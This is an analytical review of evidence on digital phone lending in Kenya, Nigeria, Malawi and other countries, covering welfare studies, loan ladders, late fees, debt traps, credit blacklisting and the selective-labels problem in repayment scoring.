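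The two late fees on a $1.40 loan total about 30 cents. With sums this small, a lender can mislead most of its customers without changing their food security or savings enough for a survey to detect. The welfare results therefore don't show that the lender treated people fairly.

### Nigeria: less depression, measured early

The Nigerian study is the only one of the four in which researchers worked with the lender to set up a lottery. *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results, and an earlier version, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), describes the trial in more detail. The lender lends through a smartphone app and charges 15 to 22 percent a month. Between August 2019 and February 2020, it randomly assigned 46,937 new applicants to two groups. It approved everyone in the first group, whatever their credit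 score, unless the application looked fraudulent. Applicants in the second group had to pass the usual credit score check. A second lottery set the size of the first loan offer, from 1,000 to 13,000 naira (about $3 to $35).

The researchers invited applicants by text message to take a phone survey about three months later, and analysed 1,618 responses. Automatic approval mainly affected applicants with scores below the cutoff, who would otherwise have been refused. It raised their borrowing from the lender by about $30 on average, and they borrowed less from friends and family.

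It also raised their subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.49. The measure combines life satisfaction with a standard nine-question depression screen, and most of the improvement came from lower depression. The effect is large compared with that of cash transfers, which improved mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations in a research review that Björkegren and colleagues cite, even though the average transfer was 11 times the extra borrowing in this trial. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that a small sum can help a lot when it arrives just as someone needs it. That is plausible, but because so little money was involved, the true effect is more likely to be in the lower part of that interval.

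The timing of the survey may also have made the loans look more beneficial than they were. Applicants had not yet repaid 46 percent of the credit they had received, so many were benefiting from loans they still had to pay back.

Another concern is that the final sample includes only 4.1 percent of the people who faced the usual score and 2.8 percent of those approved automatically. Much of this gap arose because the researchers excluded people who had never received a credit score, who were more common in the automatically approved group. The two groups look similar in age, education and other recorded traits, and the researchers weighted the responses to balance enrollment dates between them. But the groups could still differ in unrecorded ways, such as how anxious people were when they applied.

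Approval had no significant effect on income, spending, savings, resilience to shocks or women's economic empowerment. According to the published abstract, the trial can rule out large effects in either direction, but the size of the effects it can rule out varies by outcome. For one measure of resilience, the 2022 figures exclude a fall of more than about 0.14 standard deviations. For household spending, they are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 40 percent to a rise of about 65 percent. The researchers were likely to detect a drop in spending only if it fell by roughly half or more.

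In the lottery over loan size, larger offers also had no significant effect on well-being. The estimated gain from an offer of 13,000 naira instead of 1,000 was about 0.08 standard deviations. The true effect could be a modest benefit or none.

### Tala's Kenyan lottery

The most favourable results come from the app lender Tala. In April 2018, it began testing its scoring model by approving a small number of Kenyan applicants the model would have rejected. Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) analysed the outcomes in a draft, *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, that did not name the lender. *The Accounting Review* published the study as Chen, Kang and colleagues (2025). The loans averaged 3,675 shillings ($36) for 27 days, at 15 percent interest. Borrowers in the study took an average of 4.5 loans over 158 days.

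The researchers measured financial well-being mainly from phone data that Tala collected when people applied for loans. They compared 5,023 randomly approved borrowers with 4,352 rejected applicants who had similar credit scores. Relative to the rejected group, the average payment mentioned in borrowers' text messages rose by 14.9 percent, and borrowers travelled to 9.4 percent more cities. Their reported monthly income rose by 20.8 percent. The gains were greater for people who borrowed for business, and there was some evidence that they were also greater for people without a credit bureau score.

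These economic benefits are much larger than those the other studies found, but the main analysis leaves out the people most likely to have been harmed. Tala collected this data only when someone applied, so the researchers could measure changes only for people who applied at least twice. Tala did not let borrowers reapply until they had repaid, so the sample contains no one who defaulted, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The rejected applicants in the comparison group also had to reapply, but they had nothing to repay first.

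Suppose 70 percent of approved applicants repay and become 15 percent better off, while 30 percent default and become 35 percent worse off. The average effect is zero, but researchers who could observe only the people who repaid would report a gain of 15 percent. A larger sample would not correct the error. Neither would matching people by their initial scores, because two applicants with the same score can fare very differently once they have a loan.

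Chen and colleagues partly address this with data that the app collects in the background, whether or not the person applies again. The results for payments and travel were similar. However, people disappear from this data if they uninstall the app, and those who have stopped paying have an obvious reason to uninstall it. The income figures come from loan applications, where people want to look creditworthy and may overstate their earnings.

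According to the 2024 draft, Tala designed and ran the experiment on its own, and the researchers received the data afterwards. In Devex's *Can a $40 loan change a life?*, the researchers describe their work as a collaboration with the company. Other accounts give Tala a smaller role. Tala (2025) presents the study as "independent research", and a co-author and a Tala manager told Zawya that the company only shared anonymised data. They also said the two sides had committed to publishing the results whatever they showed, which reduces the risk that an unfavourable result would have stayed hidden. Tala's involvement does not make the findings wrong, but it means that readers depend on the company for the fairness of the lottery as well as for the data.

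### What harm could have gone unnoticed

The table compares the four studies. The last column shows roughly the smallest average harm from access that researchers would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting.

| Study | People analysed | Typical loan | Follow-up | Detectable average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, Kenya | 4,136 | $4.80 | 18 to 24 months | 8.4 points more households giving up an expense after a shock |
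| Brailovskaya and colleagues, Malawi | 3,996 | $1.40 | 3 to 9 months | 0.24 standard deviations in food security, or 11.5 points in satisfaction with finances |
| Björkegren and colleagues, Nigeria | 1,618 | $15 (first loan) | About 3 months | 0.30 standard deviations in well-being, or 0.22 in resilience |
| Chen and colleagues, Kenya | 9,375 | $36 | 158 days on average | No harm to defaulters, at any size, in the main analysis |

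An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. If one in 20 of the approved Nigerian applicants had become worse off by one standard deviation, and the loans had not affected anyone else, average well-being would have fallen by 0.05 standard deviations, a sixth of the smallest change the trial could reliably detect. One in 20 of the 2.8 million people who borrowed from M-Shwari in its early years would be 140,000 people.

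Researchers could look for such a minority by comparing the share of each group in serious difficulty. In the Nigerian survey, 10 percent of respondents showed signs of moderate or severe depression. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to be likely to detect an increase from 10 to 12 percent. The Nigerian trial had less than half that number in its two groups combined.

Costs fell unevenly among the Malawian borrowers. In the loan records, 46.5 percent of them paid late fees at least twice, and 16 percent paid the maximum late fee at least twice. Those who paid the most tended to be better educated and to use mobile money more, and they were not the poorest. The records do not show whether these fees made anyone's life substantially worse.

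### Why surveys and complaints look worse

Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* (2024) summarises an evidence review that the organisation produced with the Center for Effective Global Action. The review found no harm in the causal studies. However, it also covers descriptive studies, which record what happens to borrowers without comparing them with similar non-borrowers, and these document debt stress, hidden prices, overcharging, fraud and abusive debt collection. The review concludes that digital credit has brought the average customer modest gains in subjective well-being but no economic benefit, and that borrowers need stronger protection.

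The weight that descriptive evidence deserves depends on the harm. Valentine Amondi, a trader in western Kenya, told Zawya that she took a 10,000-shilling loan from a digital lender but received 6,000, because the lender deducted 4,000 in interest upfront. Its agents began calling for repayment within days. A control group isn't needed to establish that the loan led to the deduction and the calls.

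Debt stress is harder to interpret, because people often borrow when they are already in trouble. Surveys of borrowers can show that many are struggling, but not how many would have struggled anyway. After a shock, 68 percent of the M-Shwari households just below the cutoff had cut back on food, medicine or other expenses, and most of them had no M-Shwari loan. A survey finding that two-thirds of phone borrowers had done the same would not, on its own, show that the loans were to blame.

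The loans in the experiments were small by current standards. Amondi's loan was about 20 times the average in the M-Shwari study. The average among Kenya's supervised lenders in December 2025 was 16,341 shillings, 34 times the M-Shwari average, and inflation explains only a small part of the difference. A household may miss a few meals because of a bad $5 loan, but it could lose much of a month's income to one of $130.

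There is little good evidence on larger loans. In the Nigerian lottery, first offers went up to only about $35. Chen and colleagues found greater benefits among people who borrowed more, but how much they borrowed was not randomly assigned. Customers usually have to repay one loan before they can get another, so those who borrowed most were probably also coping best.

Default also had milder consequences in most of these studies than it can have elsewhere. The Nigerian lender charged no late fee and only refused to lend to defaulters again. Airtel threatened to report defaulters to a credit bureau but told the researchers it had not done so. Tala reported them until April 2020, but its defaulters are missing from the main analysis. Only the M-Shwari study both involved a lender that reported defaults and followed people long enough to capture some of the effects of a negative listing. About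 7 percent of that sample defaulted on their first loan, so even severe effects on them would barely have changed the average.

Lenders that agree to work with researchers may also treat customers better than those that do not. Robinson and colleagues note that the studies cover major providers, which might be more trustworthy than other lending apps. Tala, for example, told researchers that it does not contact a defaulter's friends and family. Omri Even-Tov, who co-wrote the study, warned that its findings may not apply to lenders with predatory practices. The Malawian case shows that a lender can cooperate and still treat customers badly, but the worst lenders are unlikely to give outsiders their loan records. According to Robinson and colleagues, the borrowers studied are also better educated than average and appear to be much better off, so they may be able to absorb a bad loan more easily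 than other people.

The comparison groups also included people with digital debt. In Nigeria, 45 percent of the people who faced the usual score had a loan from somewhere else. In the M-Shwari study, 46 percent of those below the cutoff had a loan of some kind, often from M-Shwari itself. The experiments therefore measure the effect of getting somewhat more credit from one lender. If easy phone loans have left many households owing money to several lenders, people in both groups could be worse off than they would be without the industry, and comparing them would not show it.

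The studies provide little evidence about the customers whom lenders consider safest. The M-Shwari sample came from a range of scores that covers about 15 percent of new customers. In a separate sample of accounts, people in that range borrowed only about two-fifths as much as the average customer. The random approvals in Nigeria and at Tala mainly affected people whom the lender would otherwise have refused. The Nigerian lottery over loan size included safer applicants, but it varied only how much they could borrow at first.

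This leaves out people like applicant A in the earlier example, who almost always repays but is worse off for borrowing. Such people would be among a lender's most valued customers, and no experiment has estimated how many exist. To find out, a lender would have to reject some of its safest applicants at random and give up the profit it expected from them.

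## Repeat loans, rising limits and debt that does not clear

Lenders most value customers who keep borrowing and repaying. Those customers' repayment is also the hardest to interpret, because someone who takes several loans in a row can use each new loan to replace the money she spent repaying the last.

### Why lenders use a loan ladder

A loan ladder lets a lender find out who will not repay while loans are still small, and the promise of a higher limit gives other borrowers a reason to repay. Carlson (2018), in *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets*, studied an African app lender that depended on this system. First loans were $10 or less, later ones could reach $500, and anyone who defaulted could never borrow again. The lender had few other ways to enforce repayment, because the loans were too small to justify going to court and a bad credit record means little to people who can't get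 bank loans anyway.

The threat of being cut off may not be enough to make a borrower repay. Carlson cites an argument that the economists Bulow and Rogoff made about government debt. A borrower who must repay $11 to get another $10 loan would do better to keep the $11. The lender can make repaying worthwhile by offering $20 next time, which is one reason limits rise.

A ladder also produces good repayment data if the lender counts loans rather than borrowers. A borrower can add many repaid loans to the lender's records but only one default, because the lender then cuts her off. In Carlson's data, about 9 percent of loans ended in default, but about half of borrowers eventually defaulted. First-time borrowers defaulted 14 percent of the time, and repeat borrowers defaulted on about 6 percent of their loans. At those rates, a borrower would have about a 50 percent chance of defaulting by her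 tenth loan.

Repeat borrowers with good repayment records do not always get cheaper credit. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Report on the Competition Authority of Kenya Digital Credit Market Inquiry* (2021) analyses account records from several Kenyan lenders. At one of them, customers who had never paid a penalty were paying more than the average price after their seventh loan, even allowing for a general price increase.

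### Six loans to one borrower

Suppose a woman runs a vegetable stall and keeps some cash for buying stock. Lender A charges 10 percent for 30 days, and another 10 percent on any principal still unpaid after that. Lender B charges 15 percent for 30 days. Each month she can pay the fees from her takings, but she cannot spare enough to also repay the principal.

She borrows 1,000 shillings from A for medicine. On day 30 she pays the fee from her takings and the 1,000 from her stock money. A then raises her limit, and she borrows 1,500 the same day, using 1,000 to replace the stock money and 500 to buy food. A month later she does the same and borrows an extra 500 for school costs.

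On day 120 she has spent her cash on vegetables she has not yet sold, so she misses the due date and A charges the late fee. Ten days later she borrows 2,000 from B to pay A. When B's loan falls due, she repays it with the money she uses to buy stock, then borrows from A again to replace it.

| Loan | Day taken | Lender | Amount | New money to spend | Fees | Result in the lender's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
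| 1 | 0 | A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Repaid on time |
| 2 | 30 | A | 1,500 | 500 | 150 | Repaid on time |
| 3 | 60 | A | 2,000 | 500 | 200 | Repaid on time |
| 4 | 90 | A | 2,000 | 0 | 400 | Repaid 10 days late |
| 5 | 130 | B | 2,000 | 0 | 300 | Repaid on time |
| 6 | 160 | A | 2,000 | 0 | 200 | Repaid on time |
| Total | | | 10,500 | 2,000 | 1,350 | No defaults |

By day 190 the two lenders have lent 10,500 shillings and collected 11,850. If A counts a loan as bad only when it is more than 15 days late, all six loans count as successes. The household has had 2,000 shillings to spend and has paid 1,350 in fees. She is still 2,000 shillings short of what she needs to stock the stall, so she needs a seventh loan. Neither lender has a full record of her borrowing. She appears in B's records as a punctual customer, and in A's as apparently free of debt between days 130 and 160.

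Her borrowing fits the definition of a debt trap, since most of it replaced money she had just used to repay earlier loans. But a successful trader could have exactly the same loan records. If the trader bought stock with each 2,000-shilling loan and made a profit of 500 shillings on it, the 200-shilling fee would be a sensible business expense, and it would make sense to borrow again the same day.

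### When a late payer earns the lender more

Lender A earned twice as much from the fourth loan as from the third, although the amount was the same. Whether lateness pays in general depends on how many late borrowers never pay at all. On a loan of 1,000 shillings, A earns 100 from a punctual borrower. It earns 200 from a late borrower who eventually pays, and loses 1,000 on one who does not. If q is the chance that a late borrower never pays, she is worth more to A than a punctual one when

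200 × (1 − q) − 1,000 × q > 100,

which is true when q is below 1/12, or about 8 percent.

One example is Kutchova, the Malawian phone loan with the undisclosed late fees. In the loan records that Brailovskaya and colleagues analysed, punctual borrowers paid back 110 percent of what they had borrowed, and those who paid late but in full paid back 127 percent. However, about a quarter of late loans were never fully repaid, so the lender recovered only about 98 percent of the principal on late loans overall. It made its money from people who paid late but in full, and their fees covered the losses on people who defaulted.

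Some of these borrowers had the money to repay on time and could have avoided the late fee by sending it themselves a little earlier. When a loan passed its deadline, Airtel added the fee and then tried to take the full amount from the borrower's mobile-money account. A surprisingly large share of loans were repaid in full within hours after the deadline, which Brailovskaya and colleagues attribute to these automatic withdrawals.

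The scoring model may also have favoured customers who pay late but reliably. The firm that built it predicted how profitable each customer would be, and among new borrowers with the lowest limit, those with higher scores paid more in late fees. But they may have paid more because they borrowed more often, and the researchers did not know what data went into the score, so the claim that the model's objective led to the late fees is an inference.

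Other lenders gain less when customers repay late. A customer who repays M-Shwari a month late pays the bank as much as one who repays on time and immediately borrows the same sum again. The lender in Carlson's study charged no late fees.

### Larger loans and later defaults

Carlson used two changes in the lender's rules to test how loan size affects default. In late 2015 and early 2016, new customers with risk scores above a cutoff could borrow $10, while those below it could borrow only $5. Comparing people on either side of the cutoff, Carlson found that the larger loan raised default on the first loan by 6 to 8 percentage points, from an average of 17.7 percent. It did not change the share of borrowers who eventually defaulted.

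The second test concerned the size of customers' second loans. The lender usually offered $20 to customers who had paid enough of their first loan's instalments on time, and $10 to the rest. It twice lowered this requirement for a few weeks without telling anyone, so customers with middling records received $20 in some weeks and $10 in others. Carlson compared changes in their default rate with changes among customers who always received $20.

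Doubling the second loan reduced default on that loan by 2.9 percentage points, a large effect given an average default rate of 5 percent. But it raised the share of borrowers who eventually defaulted by 8.6 points, against an average of about 51 percent, and those borrowers had moved up to larger loans by the time they defaulted. A lender that compared the two policies only on the next repayment would choose the larger loan and end up with more defaulters, who owed more.

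Here repayment fails as a proxy even for the lender's own interests, because the lender measures it too soon. Carlson's simulations suggest that this lender would have profited most from a ladder that started with a fairly large loan and rose at a moderate rate. A very steep ladder may therefore be a mistake that a profit-seeking lender would want to correct.

Carlson's explanation is that some borrowers repay small loans to qualify for a large one, then keep the money. Several findings support this. The improvement on the second loan came from people who took it within a day of repaying the first. Of the borrowers who typically came back within a day, 72 percent eventually defaulted, compared with 34 percent of slower borrowers. Borrowers had paid nothing on 76 percent of the loans that ended in default.

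The same findings would also fit people who depend on each new loan to repay the last. They too would borrow again at once, and might be unable to repay if they could not get another loan. Three-quarters of the customers in the lender's surveys also used other digital lenders, but Carlson's data do not include those debts. Some of the borrowers who appeared to be acting strategically may have had debts that had outgrown their incomes.

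### Teaching borrowers, or making them wait

If people borrow repeatedly because they do not understand the costs, explaining the costs should help. Brailovskaya and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with about 26,500 Kutchova customers. The researchers offered one group a 15-minute recorded phone lesson about the fee, the due date, the existence of late fees and alternatives such as savings. They also sent this group text messages about the terms. Other groups received only the messages, a short call that mentioned Kutchova without explaining it, or nothing.

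The lesson raised the share of people who knew the basic fee by 18 percentage points, but it also increased borrowing. Over the next three months, 25 percent of the group that received nothing borrowed, and the share in the lesson group was 4 points higher. Two-thirds of those surveyed in the lesson group said the lesson had made Kutchova seem less expensive.

They repaid individual loans slightly better. The share repaid on time rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 39 percent, and the share with no repayment at all fell by 1.1 points, from 11 percent. But because they had taken more loans, new customers in the lesson group had a default rate after nine months that was 1.7 points higher than the 14.9 percent among those without the lesson. As in Carlson's study, repayment per loan improved while more borrowers ended up in default.

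The lesson group was already borrowing slightly more before the trial began, and the researchers adjusted for this. The lesson also repeated the late fee from Airtel's published terms, which was far below the real fee. The researchers doubt that the understated fee drove the extra borrowing, since most customers did not know there was a late fee. The rise in defaults also does not prove that the lesson made people worse off, because most defaulters seem to have lost only the right to borrow from Kutchova again.

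Making people wait for the money had a clearer effect on repayment. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023), in *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, studied an online lender in Mexico that sent out loans in batches, two to four times a day. Borrowers did not know about the batches, so whether they caught one or just missed it was largely luck. Missing a batch added about ten hours, which roughly doubled the wait, and raised repayment by 5.6 percentage points. This cut defaults by about a fifth, from 27 percent.

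The lender's data did not include the batch times, so Burlando and colleagues estimated them from when loans were paid out. They left out applications from the 20 minutes after each estimated cutoff because these tended to be harder to process. The result held when they changed the length of the excluded period.

The researchers could only speculate about why the delay improved repayment. It may have given borrowers time to reconsider how to use the money, or to discuss it at home. Repayment rose by 18 points among married women, with no clear change among unmarried women. People with urgent needs may also have borrowed elsewhere while they waited, and then had the money from the delayed loan available for repayment. In that case, the lender would record better repayment while the borrower's total debt went up.

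Burlando and colleagues found no evidence that delays put customers off, and concluded that the delays raised the lender's profit. If so, the lender was paying out loans faster than was most profitable. Competition may explain why it did not slow down. In the Kenyan survey by Innovations for Poverty Action, speed was among the most common reasons for choosing a mobile lender, while only 12 percent of borrowers mentioned price.

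A wait between loans might also interrupt a chain like the stallholder's. If lender A made her wait two days after each repayment, she could not replace her stock money at once, and she might borrow less or go to lender B sooner. The Mexican study does not show which she would do, because it delayed payouts by hours and measured only repayment to one lender.

### Lending again to people who defaulted

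Most lenders cut off borrowers who default, but some let them borrow again. *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, by Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues, reports a trial with borrowers who were 90 to 150 days overdue on loans from a lender in sub-Saharan Africa. One group received an offer to repay in four weekly instalments, a second received a notice that they could borrow again if they repaid, and a third received both. A comparison group received ordinary reminders, and all four groups got the same number of text messages.

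The plan raised the share of people who paid anything from 16 to 25 percent and made people 41 percent more likely to settle in full. The notice alone did not improve repayment. It may also have increased stress and made people feel less financially secure, perhaps because it reminded them that they were cut off from credit. A lender that measured only recovered money would have found the notice harmless and had little reason to stop sending it.

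In the trial, about 80 percent of those who settled their loan took another from the same lender, and about 17 percent of these new loans came on the day of repayment. The median wait was over a week, whereas the median borrower in Carlson's data took another loan on the day they repaid. The two groups are very different, since the people in the trial had gone months without credit from this lender.

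A same-day loan suggests that the borrower needed the money back at once, so the 17 percent is a rough estimate of how common rollovers were. It could be too high, because some people will have had a new use for the money. It could also be too low, because someone who borrowed from her sister to settle the debt might wait a week before taking out a new loan to repay her sister.

### Raising limits to keep customers

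Lenders consider more than how much they think a customer can repay when they set loan limits. In September 2016 Kenya capped bank lending rates at about 14.5 percent a year, which forced the bank KCB to cut the price of its phone loan from 6 percent a month to 1.1 percent. M-Shwari kept its fee of 7.5 percent a month because its bank had registered the charge as a "facilitation fee" rather than as interest. In *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing*, Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj (2026) used M-Shwari's daily records to study what happened next.

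The capped banks became more selective, and some of the people they turned away went to M-Shwari. The chance that a customer took a first M-Shwari loan on a given day rose by about 70 percent. Safer customers, who could now borrow more cheaply elsewhere, used M-Shwari less. M-Shwari raised their limits, which Narayanan and colleagues interpret as an attempt to keep them. Riskier customers put more savings into their M-Shwari accounts, since saving there is another way to raise a limit.

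M-Shwari competed for its safest customers by raising their limits the most, and left its fee unchanged. A rising limit may therefore reflect a rival's prices as much as the borrower's ability to repay. The study does not establish whether the higher limits led anyone into difficulty, and the experiments provide little evidence about the welfare of these safest customers.

Narayanan and colleagues also used a model of the market to estimate how the cap affected borrowers' welfare. With M-Shwari exempt, the cap reduced total welfare slightly. A cap on every lender would have reduced it much more, because the riskiest customers would have lost access to loans altogether. This is a serious objection to using price caps to prevent debt traps.

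However, the model estimates how much people value loans from their decisions to borrow, so the stallholder's fifth and sixth loans would probably count as benefits. The estimate is more informative about people who lose access to credit than about people who cannot get out of debt.

### Borrowing from several lenders

In the Kenyan phone survey by Innovations for Poverty Action, 33 percent of mobile borrowers said they had held more than one mobile loan at once before the pandemic reached the country in March 2020. Emergencies were the most common reason, at 52 percent, followed by loan limits that were too small, at 35 percent. Twelve percent took a second loan after failing to repay the first. Seven percent said they wanted to pay off another mobile loan, and 4 percent another kind of debt.

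The complaint about small limits suggests that the ladder may lead people to borrow from several lenders at once. A borrower who needs 3,000 shillings but has a limit of 1,000 with each lender can get the full amount only by borrowing from three of them. Each lender has kept its own risk low, but she now has three fees and three due dates.

The account records show less overlap. Only 6 percent of customers across four lenders had accounts with more than one of them, though the records leave out loans from other lenders. At one small lender, 65 percent of customers had also borrowed from at least one of the other three. Among people with accounts at several lenders, 82 percent had at some point taken a loan from a different lender within 30 days of their previous loan. At the one lender where the researchers could check, people who borrowed from several lenders also paid late and defaulted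 more often. This may be because they had too much debt, or because they were already short of money when they went to several lenders.

In *Can Digital Financial Services Improve Household Coping Capacity?*, Kirui, Vyas and colleagues (2026) used national household surveys to compare users and non-users of several phone-based services in Kenya between 2019 and 2024. People with app-based loans were less likely to have emergency savings and could get by for less time without income. Mobile banking loans did not show this pattern and were associated with somewhat better financial planning. They matched people on characteristics such as income and education, but people may still turn to lending apps because they have no savings.

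### How many Kenyans have a negative listing

The two totals given earlier for negative listings in Kenya in 2020, 2.6 million and 3.2 million, probably differ partly because they were counted at different times. *Banks face fines for locking out blacklisted borrowers* (Guguyu, 2020) reports that the number of listed accounts rose from 2.7 million to 3.2 million by March 2020, so a slightly earlier count could easily have been 2.6 million.

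The figures also measure different things. Guguyu counts accounts, while Mwesigwa and colleagues report 2.6 million people, and one person can have several listed accounts. Other figures are harder to reconcile. The Business Daily opinion column *Regulation will drive growth of digital credit* put the number of listed people above 3.5 million in about 2018, which is more than the number of accounts two years later. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *How the Credit Information Sharing System Will Work for You* gives 42 million negative records out of 378 million. Kenya has fewer than 42 million adults, so the negative records must include many for the same people.

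The two figures for tiny debts differ mainly because their thresholds differ, so both could be correct. About a million of Guguyu's 3.2 million accounts were for debts of less than 1,000 shillings, or a little under $10 at the time. Mwesigwa and colleagues' figure of 15 percent owing less than $2 comes to about 390,000 people.

According to Business Quest, some of the smallest of these listings came from fees on closed bank accounts, not phone loans. The best figure for digital credit itself is from MicroSave's *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019), which reports that 2.2 million Kenyans had failed to repay digital loans taken between 2016 and 2018, and that about half of them owed less than $10. FSD Kenya's *Digital credit audit report* (2020) puts the number of people who had ever taken a digital loan at over six million. If both figures are roughly right, as many as a third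 of borrowers had a bad loan.

The Business Daily column notes that a certificate to remove a name from the list cost 2,200 shillings, more than twice the debt of anyone who owed less than 1,000. In April 2020 the central bank ended listings for debts under 1,000 shillings and barred unregulated lenders from reporting defaulters (Munda, 2020, *CBK bars digital mobile lenders from CRB listing*).

### How much of this is a debt trap?

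Few studies have measured how often borrowers take new loans mainly to repay old ones, the pattern that defines a debt trap. The most direct evidence comes from the Kenyan survey, in which 33 percent of mobile borrowers had overlapping loans. If 7 percent of that group borrowed to repay another mobile loan, they make up about 2 percent of all mobile borrowers. Adding everyone who had failed to repay a first loan or was paying off some other debt raises the share to at most 8 percent.

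These figures come from about 140 people, some of whom may not have wanted to admit the reason. They also leave out borrowers like the stallholder in her first three months, who never had two loans at once. The true share could be considerably higher.

Same-day borrowing is much more common, but much of it probably has other explanations. Carlson found that 82 percent of repaid loans were repaid early, and that the median one was two weeks early. The stallholder would have no reason to give up her stock money two weeks before she had to, unless she wanted a higher loan limit sooner. Most people who repay that early presumably have the cash.

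The evidence of hardship is stronger than the evidence of debt traps. In the Kenyan survey, conducted during the pandemic, most mobile borrowers said they had cut back on food and other spending to repay a mobile loan, and almost half said they had left another debt unpaid because of one. Neither finding shows that borrowers were trapped in debt, because a household can cut back on food to repay a single loan and never borrow again.

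The evidence therefore supports the claim that some borrowers are in debt traps, but not that the typical repeat borrower is. App lenders could use data they already hold to better estimate how many are. Those that read customers' M-Pesa messages can check how often customers receive a loan from another lender just before repaying, and can use their own records to check how often customers borrow again within a day of repaying. A customer who keeps doing both, while the amount she owes stays the same or grows, is probably not paying off her debt.

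## Who is turned away by a repayment score

A lender learns a lot about repeat borrowers but never finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. This problem, known as selective labels, can lead the lender to keep refusing a whole group of good customers.

### Why a wrong refusal goes uncorrected

The lender from the earlier example charges 150 shillings on a loan of 1,000 and breaks even if about 87 percent of borrowers repay. Suppose 10,000 people apply each month, and 2,000 of them have thin records, meaning that their phones and credit files contain little data a model can use. The lender has never lent to such people. Its staff guess that 80 percent of them would repay, so the first scorecard excludes them all, even though 92 percent would actually repay.

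The lender lends to the other applicants and trains its next model on who repays. If the staff were too optimistic about some of these borrowers, the defaults reveal the mistake and the new model gives similar people lower scores. Moonshot, the Nairobi start-up, learned this way that large cash flows did not mean reliable repayment. But the results include nobody with a thin record, so the lender cannot use them to check the guess of 80 percent. It keeps refusing such people and gets no more information about them.

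Each of these applicants would have earned the lender 58 shillings on average (0.92 × 150 − 0.08 × 1,000). The lender therefore forgoes 116,000 shillings a month, which does not appear in its accounts. It also won't detect this loss if it tests the model only on past borrowers.

A model can sometimes correctly predict repayment for an unfamiliar group by extrapolating from similar people who did get loans, but the lender has no way to check those predictions.

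*Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* reports that digital lenders typically exclude people who fail to repay, although many defaulted because of a temporary shock. A woman who missed a payment while she was ill may be a good risk six months later, but a lender won't discover this if it never lends to her again.

### What a lottery costs

Approving some applicants at random can supply the missing repayment data. Suppose the lender randomly approves 200 of the 2,000 applicants with thin records. The table shows the results if 92 percent would repay and if only 80 percent would, as the staff guessed.

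| | 92% would repay | 80% would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery loans repaid | 184 | 160 |
| Lottery loans in default | 16 | 40 |
| Lender's profit on the lottery | +11,600 | −16,000 |
| Monthly profit from approving all 2,000 | +116,000 | −160,000 |

With 200 loans, an estimate of 92 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the lender can be fairly confident that the group is above the break-even point. With only 50 loans, the margin would be about 7.5 points, and the lender couldn't tell whether the group is above that point.

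The lender can expect the lottery to cost at most about 16,000 shillings if its guess is right, and to gain it about 1.4 million shillings over the following year if the guess is wrong. The lottery would therefore be worth running even if the staff thought there was only a 2 percent chance that the true figure was 92 rather than 80.

A lottery can also help when the guess is right on average. Suppose half of the group would repay 95 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent, which averages 80. If some input distinguishes the two halves, the lottery provides the repayment outcomes the model needs to learn the difference. Approving only the half that repays more often would then earn 92,500 shillings a month.

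The lottery also harms some borrowers. In the worse case, it leaves 40 people in default who would otherwise have owed this lender nothing, and a negative listing could harm them for years. The lender could reduce this harm by not reporting defaults on its test loans.

Loan lotteries often leave out the people lenders know least about. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a common design in which the lender approves high scorers, refuses low scorers, and holds a lottery for those in the middle. This limits the lender's losses, but if a model has wrongly given a group very low scores, nobody from that group enters the lottery.

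According to The Star (2025), the study of Tala's Kenyan lottery suggests that the usual cutoffs may be too conservative in emerging markets. But the study's evidence is about benefits to borrowers, and a loan can help a borrower and still lose money for the lender. Whether the cutoff was too strict for Tala's purposes depends on how many of the randomly approved applicants repaid.

### Profit and exclusion in three countries

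A lender with better data will not necessarily approve more disadvantaged people. *Profits and Social Impacts* (Athey, Fava and colleagues, 2026) uses data from three lotteries to estimate whom lenders would choose if they used machine learning to pursue profit.

The lotteries took place in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia, among applicants close to the lenders' approval cutoffs. The South African lender offered expensive consumer credit. Its trial appears to be the one in Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access*, where borrowers benefited on balance from loans at 200 percent a year. The Philippine data probably come from the trial in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, where a bank near Manila lent to small entrepreneurs for three months at 60 percent a year. The Bosnian trial extended credit to poorer people whom lenders usually consider too risky.

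Athey and colleagues trained models to predict the profit on each loan from what the lender knew about the applicant. They then calculated what would have happened if each lender had approved only the most profitable third. The table gives the results reported in *Profits and social impacts*, Altiorem's summary of the study. The ranges for income are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

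| | South Africa | Philippines | All three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in average profit margin | 7.4 points | 8.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Gain if lending is balanced across income groups | 3.6 points | 5.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Estimated effect on borrowers' income | +18% (−43% to +79%) | +47% (−26% to +120%) | |

In Bosnia, the models could not reliably predict which applicants would be profitable.

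The more profitable policy would have moved lending away from women, people with less education and people with lower incomes. To estimate the cost of avoiding some of this, Athey and colleagues tried a balanced policy that approved the most profitable third of applicants in each of five income groups. This kept the mix of incomes broadly the same but cut the gain in profit by about half overall and about a third in the Philippines. Balancing by income does not guarantee that women keep their share of the loans, so a lender that cared about both would need another rule, which might cost more.

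The income estimates are too imprecise to show whether the profitable policy would have helped or harmed the people it selected. By the standard used earlier for the phone-lending studies, the researchers were likely to detect only income changes of at least about 87 percent in South Africa or 104 percent in the Philippines.

The finding that women and poorer people would be excluded also comes from a calculation about a policy that none of these lenders adopted. A lender might not want to adopt it, because making a third as many loans at a higher margin can bring in less money in total. The policy makes most sense for a lender that has limited capital and can find more applicants like the ones it prefers. None of the three was a phone lender, so models trained on phone data might favour different people.

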